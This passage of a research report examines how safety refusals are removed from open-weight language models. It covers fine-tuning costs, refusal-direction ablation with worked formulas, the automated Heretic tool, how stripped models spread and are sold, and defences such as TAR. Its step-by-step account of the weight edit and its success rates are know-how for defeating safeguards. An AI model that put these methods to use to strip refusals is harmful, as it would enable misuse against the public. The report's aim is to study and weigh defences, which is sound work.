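| GPUs | 1 | 24 |
| Hours per run | 0.083 | 1.25 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $2.08 | $2.08 |
| Cost of one run | $0.17 | $62 |
| Cost of 30 runs | $5 | $1,900 |

The last row allows for trial and error, since Hossain and colleagues tried 30 configurations on each of their larger models. The true cost for Kimi K3 could easily be several times higher or lower. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation, but splitting a model across machines wastes time. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives a figure of about $1,200 for removing the safeguards of GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, so the general scale seems plausible.

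Even $1,900 would not stop a determined group, so a model's size matters more because of the equipment and knowledge it demands. A small model fits on a gaming GPU, which *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports renting for about 81 cents an hour. Training a model the size of Kimi K3 takes several connected machines and someone who can divide the training among them and diagnose failed runs. Using the altered model then requires much of the same hardware, whereas someone using a prompt on a hosting company's copy needs neither the hardware nor the training skills.

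### Removing refusals and adding ability

A prompt can supply information or draw out an ability that a model already has, but its effect ends with the conversation. Fine-tuning can also teach a model facts or skills that stay in its weights. Teaching them takes much more work than removing refusals. *SERA* used 40 GPU-days (960 GPU-hours) to make a 32-billion-parameter model better at programming, while Volkov removed the refusals of a model twice that size in less than one GPU-hour.

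Adding knowledge that a model never had is harder than undoing its refusals. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers filtered text related to biological risks out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models scored close to random guessing on tests of that knowledge, and fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of the missing material still did not bring them level with unfiltered models. Ten examples are enough to undo a refusal because the model already contains the relevant knowledge, so the same method does not work when that knowledge is missing.

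OpenAI made the most thorough attempt to add dangerous abilities to an open-weight model, before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the most harm an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch.

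The researchers first removed the refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with slight changes to the training settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and expert material, and separately in cybersecurity, on 264 hacking puzzles that it could attempt in a working computer environment. They compared the results with those of three leading open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3.

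Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

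Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding the browser. So even this well-funded effort got much of its benefit from making existing knowledge available, which a successful prompt-level attack can also do.

In cybersecurity, further training barely helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had not refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time or persisting with a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those skills.

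OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" capability level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that result because it was deciding whether to release its own model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made those models look weaker than they would be after an attacker fine-tuned them.

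The cybersecurity result is also an outdated guide to what open-weight models can do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete software exploits on its own. An attacker with such a model has less need to improve its abilities and more to gain from any method that gets past its refusals.

### How much skill it still takes

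Careless fine-tuning can badly damage a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen3-8B's weights and chose the settings that gave the highest harmfulness score, its accuracy on a difficult general knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 percent. The model complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the knowledge needed to answer them usefully. The researchers avoided this by trying 40 configurations for each attack and rejecting any that reduced general ability by more than a tenth. An attacker has to do something similar, as well as obtain suitable examples and notice when a fluent answer is wrong. Adding new abilities takes even more expertise. Wallace and colleagues think a novice probably could not have assembled some of their biology data.

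Hosted training services let customers fine-tune models without GPUs of their own, but the provider can inspect what they send. For *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), researchers did most of their training of small open-weight models through Tinker, a LoRA service from Thinking Machines Lab that charges by the token. OpenAI's checks did not catch the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded in 2023. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that by June 2025 OpenAI's service was running a safety evaluation during fine-tuning, and that GPT-4o-mini was slightly safer on average after fine-tuning. That study used harmless training data, so it does not show whether the new checks would stop an attack. Someone with downloaded weights can avoid such checks by training on rented GPUs.

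Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, can do much of the trial and error. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an agent built medical AI models for clinicians. In each of up to 30 rounds, it made one change to the training code, ran the training for up to half an hour, and kept the change only if the results improved. Finding fine-tuning settings that remove refusals without damaging a model is a similar search. A hosted agent might refuse the job if the user stated its purpose, but much of the work looks like ordinary fine-tuning, and a user could run an open-weight agent instead. Agents probably make fine-tuning practical for some people who cannot program, but none of these studies measured how many would do it.

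## Removing the refusal direction from the weights

Refusal-direction ablation, the other method of weight-level removal, needs no training run and no example replies.

### Finding the direction

As a language model processes a request, it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. This list is called an activation, and each layer reads it and adds to the numbers in it. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that an activation further along a direction expresses the concept more strongly.

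Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

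Dividing the difference by its length gives r a length of 1, so r represents only a direction. Suppose each activation had just two numbers, averaging (5, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8).

The researchers tested whether r affects refusal, because the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests might have reflected only their topic and tone. In all 13 models, deleting r from the activations made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

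### Making the deletion permanent

To delete r from an activation x, we first measure how far x extends in the direction of r. This quantity, written rᵀx, comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. We then subtract that much of r:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

For x = (5, 5), rᵀx = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6) from x gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6). Then rᵀx′ = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so x′ has no component along r.

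The harmless average, (2, 1), has a component of 2 along r, and removing that component also gives (0.8, −0.6). The two averages differed only along r, so later layers now receive the same numbers for both. But this also changes the harmless average, which had no refusal to remove. Shifts like this are one way ablation can damage a model's other abilities.

Deleting r from every activation while the model runs takes special software. A weight edit avoids this. The parts of the model that add to the activation do so by multiplying some input z by a matrix of weights W. The edit replaces W with

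W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

For any input z, the edited matrix outputs W′z = Wz − r(rᵀWz), which is the original output with its component along r removed. The edited model runs in ordinary software.

Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of ablating a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. Volkov fine-tuned a model of that size for under $2.50 in the same year, so ablation's main advantage is its simplicity rather than its price. It requires only two sets of requests and some arithmetic.

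### From a research technique to a program

At first, using this technique well required some knowledge of how models work inside. The result depends heavily on where in the model the direction is measured and how strongly it is removed, and people usually made those choices by hand. Early tools also failed on many models. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four free tools on 16 models, and one of the older tools worked on only five because it relied on a research library that had to support each model's design.

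Heretic, a free program released in late 2025, makes the choices by trial and error. It edits the model, tests the result, and uses the score to decide what to try next. Each version gets two scores. One is the number of harmful requests it still refuses. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the edited model's predictions on harmless requests have moved from the original's:

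D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

Here P(i) is the probability the original model gives token i, and Q(i) is the probability the edited model gives it. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. The program searches for versions that score low on both measures. Its user does not need to know what an activation is. It worked on all 16 of Young's models.

NPR reports that Heretic needs only two lines of instructions from the user and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Such a laptop has enough memory only for small models. Financial Times reporters used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times'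 *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

Automation has removed most of the skill from making the edit, and the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face rose about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026. Checking the edit still takes some skill. The program's search is partly random, so someone who runs it once may get a poor version without realising it. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) found that repeating the search on the same small models changed their refusal rate on harmful requests by a median of 9 percentage points, and once by 25.

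### Are newer models harder to strip?

Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, has reported that deleting a direction works well on older models but is often "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. He wrote an alternative that adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce internal outputs close to those of harmless requests, while keeping the outputs for harmless requests as they were. This method doesn't look for a direction. If newer models resist the older technique, their developers may have made some progress in protecting open weights.

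Young's 2026 study is the first independent test of that claim. It compared five pairs of models, each an older and a newer model from the same family. Young ran Heretic on every model with the same requests, 100 trials per method, and the same limit on how far the model's predictions could drift. Young used three direction-based methods on the larger models and four on the smallest pair, plus Weidmann's optimisation-based method on all of them. Young then tested the edited models on 972 harmful requests not used in the search, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not.

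The first three columns of figures show how much more often the newer model refused than the older one, in percentage points. The last column shows the percentage of requests each model still refused after whichever edit worked best on it.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After optimisation-based edit | Still refused after best edit, older → newer |
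|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6 → 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7 → 18.0 |

Newer models were not uniformly harder to strip of refusals. Compared with their predecessors, they kept between 1 point fewer and 37 points more of their refusals after direction-based edits, and between 26 fewer and 34 more after the optimisation-based edit. Olmo 3.1 fits Weidmann's account best, since it kept many more refusals than its predecessor under the direction-based methods, but the newer, optimisation-based method still removed them. The large Qwen pair shows the opposite pattern, as the optimisation-based method lost more effectiveness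 on the newer model than the direction-based methods did.

Several of these differences could be due to chance. Young ran each search on the larger models only once, and in the smallest pair, the 14-point increase after the optimisation-based edit fell to zero in a second run. Young estimated the random variation in two ways. Among these changes in the edited models, only OLMo's 37-point increase clearly exceeded both estimates.

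The results also depend on which requests are tested. Gemma's small increase under the direction-based methods came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, which the newer model refused 49 points more often than the older one, while it refused the other 772 requests 7 points less often. Some newer models also refused more often before editing. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, refused 18 points more often than its predecessor before the edits and about as often after them, so the edits removed more refusals from the newer model.

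The last column is the most relevant to misuse because an attacker can try every method and keep the best result. The newer models refused between 74 and 90 percent of the requests before editing, and none refused more than 18 percent after the best edit. Testing only one method can be misleading. The simplest direction-based edit failed on Gemma 4, which still refused 90 percent of requests, but the optimisation-based edit cut refusals to less than 1 percent. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release.

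Even the last column probably overstates how well these models resist. Young also tested versions published by other people. One version of Qwen3.8 27B refused only 1.4 percent of the requests, compared with 14.0 percent for Young's best version. The figures for Olmo 3.1 were 0.7 and 10.8 percent. The general ability of these published versions changed by less than a point on average. Young switched off the models' written reasoning and took one reply to each request, so the study does not show how an edited model behaves when it reasons first.

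### One direction or several

Olmo 3.1 may resist because its refusals depend on more than one direction, so deleting one leaves others in place. Young did not measure this. Another possible explanation is that a later step restores part of the deleted direction. In the Gemma and OLMo models, this step multiplies each number in a layer's output by its own factor. In the two-number example, deletion left (0.8, −0.6). Factors of 1 and 0.5 would change this to (0.8, −0.3), which extends 0.24 units along r instead of zero.

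Correcting for this leak in one of the methods reduced the remaining refusals in all four Gemma and OLMo models. But Olmo 3.1's refusal rate under the corrected method was still 57 points higher than OLMo 2's, so the leak explains little of the difference between them.

Other researchers have looked for additional directions more directly. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did not average activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until deleting it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and deleting it left replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They found whole regions of directions with these effects. If b₁ and b₂ are two such directions at right angles, then every mixture

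λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ at least 0 and not both 0

also controls refusal. They call the region a concept cone, and found cones with up to five dimensions.

Two directions at right angles may still affect each other, because deleting one early in the model can change how strongly later layers express the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which deleting either direction had to leave the model's use of the other unchanged. Several refusal directions passed, which is fairly strong evidence that the models studied have more than one mechanism for refusing.

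In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request that models decline, including hate speech, help with crime, questions with missing information and tasks that a language model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the angle between two of these directions was typically about 53 to 66 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6).

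Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The more of a direction the researchers added, the more often the model refused both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Deleting the safety direction showed a clearer difference between the categories. The model stopped refusing most harmful requests but still declined about 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete, unclear or beyond its abilities.

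These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because a model can contain several directions that affect refusal while one of them accounts for most refusals of harmful requests. Young's 2026 literature review cites two more studies that fit this reading. Wang and colleagues found that they could control safety refusals along a single dimension. Pan and colleagues found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B and smaller ones that adjust its effect, such as a direction for role-play.

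The dispute over the number of directions has limited practical importance for someone who wants harmful answers. The refusals that survived in Joad and colleagues' experiment were mostly to questions the model could not answer properly anyway. Deleting more directions also does not reliably remove more refusals. In Young's study, a method that deleted four directions left more refusals than the best single-direction method in seven of the ten models, although Young's version of it may have been weaker than the original. The optimisation-based method can be used without knowing how many directions there are. The number matters more to anyone designing a defence against ablation, because protecting one direction may leave others exposed.

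### What the edit does to other abilities

Deleting a direction usually does little harm to a model's general abilities. The main exception in Arditi and colleagues' tests was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues measured the same effect in seven models. Deleting the averaged direction lowered scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Deleting a direction they had trained to leave harmless replies alone lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4 points. So at least part of the loss comes from imprecise deletion and is avoidable.

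Math scores can fall much more. Young (2025) tested three models on school arithmetic problems before and after editing. The largest gain and the largest loss were both in Yi 1.5 9B, which scored 70.9 percent before editing, 72.4 percent after one tool (a gain of 1.5 points) and 52.1 percent after Heretic (a loss of 18.8). The same Heretic edit lowered its score on a broad knowledge test by only 1.6 points. Problems with several steps are a more sensitive test because one mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. Young edited each model only once with each tool, but a loss of 18.8 points is far larger than the margin of error.

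The effects were milder overall in the 2026 study. Across 42 edited models, the average change on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. But pushing harder for compliance could lower scores much more. The correction for the leak described above reduced Gemma 4's refusal rate by another 20 points, but its average score also fell by 21 points, and its score on one programming test fell by 53.

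Heretic's own safety check would not have revealed the loss of ability, because it calculates the divergence only for the first token of each reply. In Young's data, this figure had almost no correlation with the loss (−0.03), while divergence measured over whole replies had a correlation of −0.48. An edited model can begin its answers just as the original would and still go wrong later. A user who asks for a recipe or an essay may never notice, but one who needs a long calculation or working code could be relying on a damaged model.

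Removing refusals also does little to make a weak model more capable. Young cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which ablation raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 percent, but raised its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Why counting refusals misleads

Heretic and similar tools detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or words such as "illegal". This is fast and works reasonably well on unedited models, but edited models often warn that something is illegal and then explain how to do it. Research by Zhao and colleagues, which Young cites, suggests that this happens because models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Ablation can remove the refusal and leave whatever prompts the warning.

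In the 2025 comparison, keyword matching classed 72.2 percent of 900 replies from edited models as non-refusals. A classifier trained to recognise refusals classed 95.7 percent that way, and the two methods disagreed mostly over answers with disclaimers. Keyword matching makes ablation look less effective than it is. The comparison's main results also rely on it, including the finding that one model still refused 54 of 100 harmful requests after editing, so they may overstate how much the models resist ablation.

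Keyword counts can also miss refusals, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' tests of Vicuna. Young's 2026 paper mentions an informal test by a Heretic contributor in which keywords found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests and a judge model found more than 33. In Young's own data, keyword counts over the opening of each reply matched the judge's almost exactly on average, but for a typical model they were 7 points too high or too low. Over full replies, the keyword count was 8 points higher than the judge's because it picked up warnings, many of which come late in a long answer.

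Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two methods, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Between keywords and the judge, it was 0.73 for unedited models and 0.40 for the larger models after editing. Two judge models agreed much better, at 0.82, but they may share the same mistakes, and no person checked the replies. Heretic also uses its keyword count to choose between edited versions, so the version it selects may simply be the one that best avoids the listed phrases.

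A second classifier judged only 75 percent of the replies that were not refusals to be harmful, so even a correct count of refusals does not measure how many answers were harmful. Young also cut every reply off at 512 tokens, and about two-thirds of the non-refusals reached that limit. The judges therefore often saw only the first part of an answer and could not tell whether the rest would have been useful.

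## Models and services with the safeguards already removed

Only the first person to remove a model's refusals has to pay for the work, because anyone can copy the altered file. Split among 10,000 users, Vonk's figure of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3 would come to 12 cents each. In practice, people who alter models usually publish them for free, so later users pay only for a computer that can run them.

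Bengio and colleagues expect a lack of skill or incentive to hold many users back. Models with the safeguards already removed largely make up for the lack of skill, but not for the lack of incentive.

### From one edit to many copies

The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, traced how altered models reach users. First, someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals by fine-tuning or ablation, and uploads the result, usually to Hugging Face. The new file is generally as large as the original. At 16 bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which is too much for many laptops.

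Somebody else then compresses the model, for example to four bits per weight, which reduces it to 4 gigabytes, and converts it into file formats that popular programs for running models at home can open. This person does not need to know how to remove refusals, and may not care whether the model has any. One of the busiest accounts doing this has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as modified to remove refusals.

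Compression does not seem to bring the refusals back. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models, and the second most compliant was a copy compressed to five bits per weight.

Someone may then add the compressed copy to the catalogue of a program such as Ollama, which can download and start a model on a personal computer with a single typed command. The end user either talks to the model there or uses an application built around it. 10a Labs found 110 applications that refer to Telegram, the messaging app. A person can message a Telegram bot without installing a model or knowing which one is answering.

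### What 10a Labs counted

The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This gave 17,727 candidates dated between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30 percent as irrelevant. The researchers also searched GitHub for applications that use a modified model, recommend one or select one by default.

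| Step | What 10a Labs found |
|---|---|
| Removing the refusals | 3,471 original modified models, from at least 1,055 accounts |
| Compressing and copying | 8,164 copies, from at least 1,011 accounts |
| Building applications | 1,643 applications on GitHub |
| Using them | No count |

That is an average of 2.4 copies per original. But 192 of the originals came from one account, and other people made about 1,800 copies of those, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about two.

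The people who remove refusals are mostly not the ones who make copies. Only 24 percent of the accounts that removed refusals also published compressed copies, and 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Most of the accounts that removed refusals (61 percent) had published a single modified model. Copying is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. The largest of these takes requests from the public and had about 3,000 discussions on its request system, so someone who wants a particular model in a form their computer can run may only need to request it.

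Copying also makes a modified model hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies remain under other accounts and in other catalogues. After 10a Labs had collected its data, one of the three largest copying accounts disappeared from the site, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs says those models persist as further copies elsewhere, which is likely, but it does not say how many.

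### More models, or easier installation?

Producers published original modified models much faster after Heretic, the automated ablation program, appeared in November 2025. The rate rose from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About 49 percent of people who used Heretic stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of those who used fine-tuning.

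Heretic may not explain the whole rise. 10a Labs attributes 54 percent of new originals in early 2026 to it. If that share held throughout the period, other methods produced about 155 originals a month, still well above the earlier average of 89. But Heretic's true share could be higher, because 38 percent of all originals have no label that identifies the tool. The earlier average also covers nearly two years, and production may already have been rising by the end of that time.

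Applications followed a different pattern. Programmers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared and at the same time as improvements to Ollama's catalogue. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, while 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of modified models, which Ollama users can install with a single command, powers 30 percent of the applications. 10a Labs concludes that the growth in applications depended more on ease of installation than on the supply of models.

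The evidence for this is partly based on timing. Open-weight models also improved during 2025, and 10a Labs did not try to separate the two effects. Still, the timing rules out the simplest explanation, that automated ablation started the growth. If 10a Labs is right, making refusals somewhat harder to remove would do little to reduce the use of modified models, as long as a few good ones remained easy to install.

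### What the applications add

General chatbots made up 37 percent of the applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 percent each. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous and reports no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents could count as ambiguous just because of the model it runs on.

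Malicious tools often add only prompts and ordinary software to a model that someone else has modified. 10a Labs describes one GitHub user who published two hacking tools, both based on the same modified model from another producer. The user added instructions, connections to other software and an interface. The 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators in the data follow a similar pattern. Because the model in these tools already complies, the system prompt only has to give it a particular job, which takes much less skill than altering the weights.

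Most of the applications seem to have attracted little interest. GitHub users can give a project a star, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, an average of about seven each. More than a third of those stars went to 109 applications based on one producer's models.

The numbers of stars and repositories (the project pages on Hugging Face and GitHub) don't measure how many people use a modified model. GPT-5 sorted the candidates in a single pass and no person checked a sample of its decisions, so the 25 percent figure has an unknown error rate. The search also left out private code, direct downloads and other hosting sites such as China's ModelScope, so it probably missed part of the supply.

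A keyword search misses any modified model whose name and description don't reveal the modification. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, call finding these models at scale the biggest barrier to studying them in depth. They started with a small set of known examples and trained a neural network to find others using a map of the connections between models and related projects. 10a Labs reports that they identified about 11,000. That is close to 10a Labs' own total of 11,635 originals and copies, although the two lists may differ a good deal.

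### Downloads and compliance

Sokhansanj, a researcher at Drexel University, came closer to measuring use by collecting download counts. A keyword search of Hugging Face up to September 9, 2025 found 8,608 repositories of modified models, with 43.1 million downloads in total. Counts were unavailable for another 10 percent or so of the repositories. The total is close to the 38.4 million downloads of a single popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

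The download counts do not measure how many people use these models. One person may download a model again each time they rent a new machine, and a single download can serve thousands of people through a public application. The search terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", so the total probably includes some models whose makers did not intend to remove refusals.

Downloads were even more concentrated than copying. Five accounts supplied 60.6 percent of them, and 20 accounts supplied 85.8 percent. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1 percent of downloads to compressed models, which is probably too low because Sokhansanj inferred compression from repository labels and counted unlabeled models as uncompressed. One account that mainly publishes compressed copies had 21.5 percent of all downloads by itself. The 10.1 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that 10a Labs exaggerates the importance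 of compression.

Sokhansanj tested compliance by sending 50 unsafe requests to the 20 modified models and to five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 percent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. The preprint, posted a month before the peer-reviewed article, reported 74.1 and 18.8 percent, and 10a Labs quotes the 74.1 figure.

The later figures are better to use. For the published article, Sokhansanj compared five judge models with a human reading of 300 replies and chose GPT-5, which agreed with the human 99.7 percent of the time on whether a model had complied, while Llama 3.3 70B agreed only 68.3 percent of the time. A different judge could easily change the average by several points.

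Compliance varied between modified models, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, and larger models were not consistently more or less compliant. On requests for harmful instructions, such as how to design a phishing scam, compliance rose from almost zero in the unmodified models to more than 75 percent in the modified ones. However, the average also includes requests that test whether models follow Chinese rules on social stability, and people elsewhere might not consider an answer to those harmful. The test included only five unmodified models for comparison, so it can't be used to measure how much each modified model had changed from its original.

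### Paying someone else to run the model

People who download a modified model for free don't need the skill to remove its safeguards, but they still need hardware that can run it. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. GLM-5.3 is far larger and needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (KIberblick, 2026). Very few people own a machine with that much. Until recently, people could not easily rent access to a modified model either. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter.

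Several companies now sell access to models with their safeguards removed. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, released the model's weights on August 28, 2026. Three days later, a startup called Abliteration.ai launched a modified version as a paid service, as 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reported. The service starts at $20 a month, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*. Customers can type requests into a web page or connect their own software, and the company offers a free trial.

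The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at security testers, content moderation teams, AI researchers and defence contractors. It offers them a service that can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request under rules they set. In one example on the page, a rule for authorised security testing allows a request for code that exploits a known software flaw, while a request for help harassing a colleague is not allowed. Such rules could help an employer control its staff, but they are little protection against a customer who means harm, because that customer writes them.

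The company does set some limits. 商傳媒 reports that the company's models will not write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. Like any host, the company could also monitor for misuse, but it advertises that it keeps no customer data by default, which would make misuse harder to investigate afterwards.

It is not well established how much dangerous help such a service gives. Mills writes that, in tests, the company's models produced code for stealing saved browser passwords and instructions for culturing dangerous pathogens, but does not say who ran the tests. The article's summary also credits the service with results that the main text attributes to safeguard-removal tools tested by the Financial Times. Modifying GLM-5.3 may make less difference than modifying a better-protected model would, because Fasano and colleagues got past the original model's safeguards between 64 and 100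 percent of the time with simple techniques. Customers may therefore be paying mainly for the hardware and the convenience.

Other companies combine the free and paid supply of modified models. Venice.ai sells access to them alongside mainstream models, and 10a Labs found prices starting at $0.20 per million input tokens. Venice.ai also commissioned a modified model from an established producer, and volunteers then published 73 copies of it on Hugging Face. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers a single connection to modified models from several providers, compares their prices, and switches providers automatically when one is unavailable.

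### What hosting platforms should allow

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The site's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether the ban covers a model that never refuses, since its maker may not have designed it for any of those purposes.

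In early October, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly advertised for offensive cyberattacks. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and left others. The same creator still offered another modified GLM-5.3, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts continued to advertise models for attacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by having it write working ransomware. If Hugging Face judges models by their descriptions, a creator can get around the policy by uploading the same weights with a reworded description.

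Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he thinks that offering the modified models to everyone is a different matter and that Hugging Face's role needs discussion. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, argues that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine" and does not mean that anyone will use it for harm. Andrew Arditi, who led the research behind ablation, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn."

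Weidmann is right that modified models have lawful uses, such as security testing. But that does not address Woodward's concern about people who would misuse a modified model if they could download one but would never modify one themselves. 10a Labs' findings about installation make it plausible that such people exist, but do not show how many there are. Taking models down would not make it easy to find out. As WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, notes, these models run on users' own computers without an internet connection, so their developers cannot monitor how people use them.

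A platform that wanted to reduce the supply of models without safeguards would achieve more by acting against a few large accounts that copy them than against hundreds of small producers. Doing so would also remove many ordinary models, since some of these accounts convert whatever people ask for. New accounts could probably take over, because much of the work is automatic.

US law put little pressure on platforms or services to decide. In late April 2026, members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of modified models. Representative Andy Ogles afterwards described such software as available on "kind of the black market", although WYSU notes that it is openly available from Hugging Face and GitHub. In September, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. At that time, according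 to 商傳媒, no federal policy required developers to build safeguards into their models, and the government's voluntary pre-release safety checks did not cover open models.

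## Whether a defence against one method holds against the others

Prefilling, ablation and fine-tuning all defeat a model's refusals, but a defence that stops one may do little against the others. Researchers often test a defence mainly against the attack they designed it to stop.

### Two defences against fine-tuning

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues trained models with two well-known defences against harmful fine-tuning, then attacked the models with two other methods, ablation and prefilling.

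One defence, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), rehearses the attack during training. At each step, the software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few steps, and measures how the copy now behaves. It then adjusts the original weights, θ, to reduce

L_TAR(θ) = average over simulated attacks of L(attack(θ))

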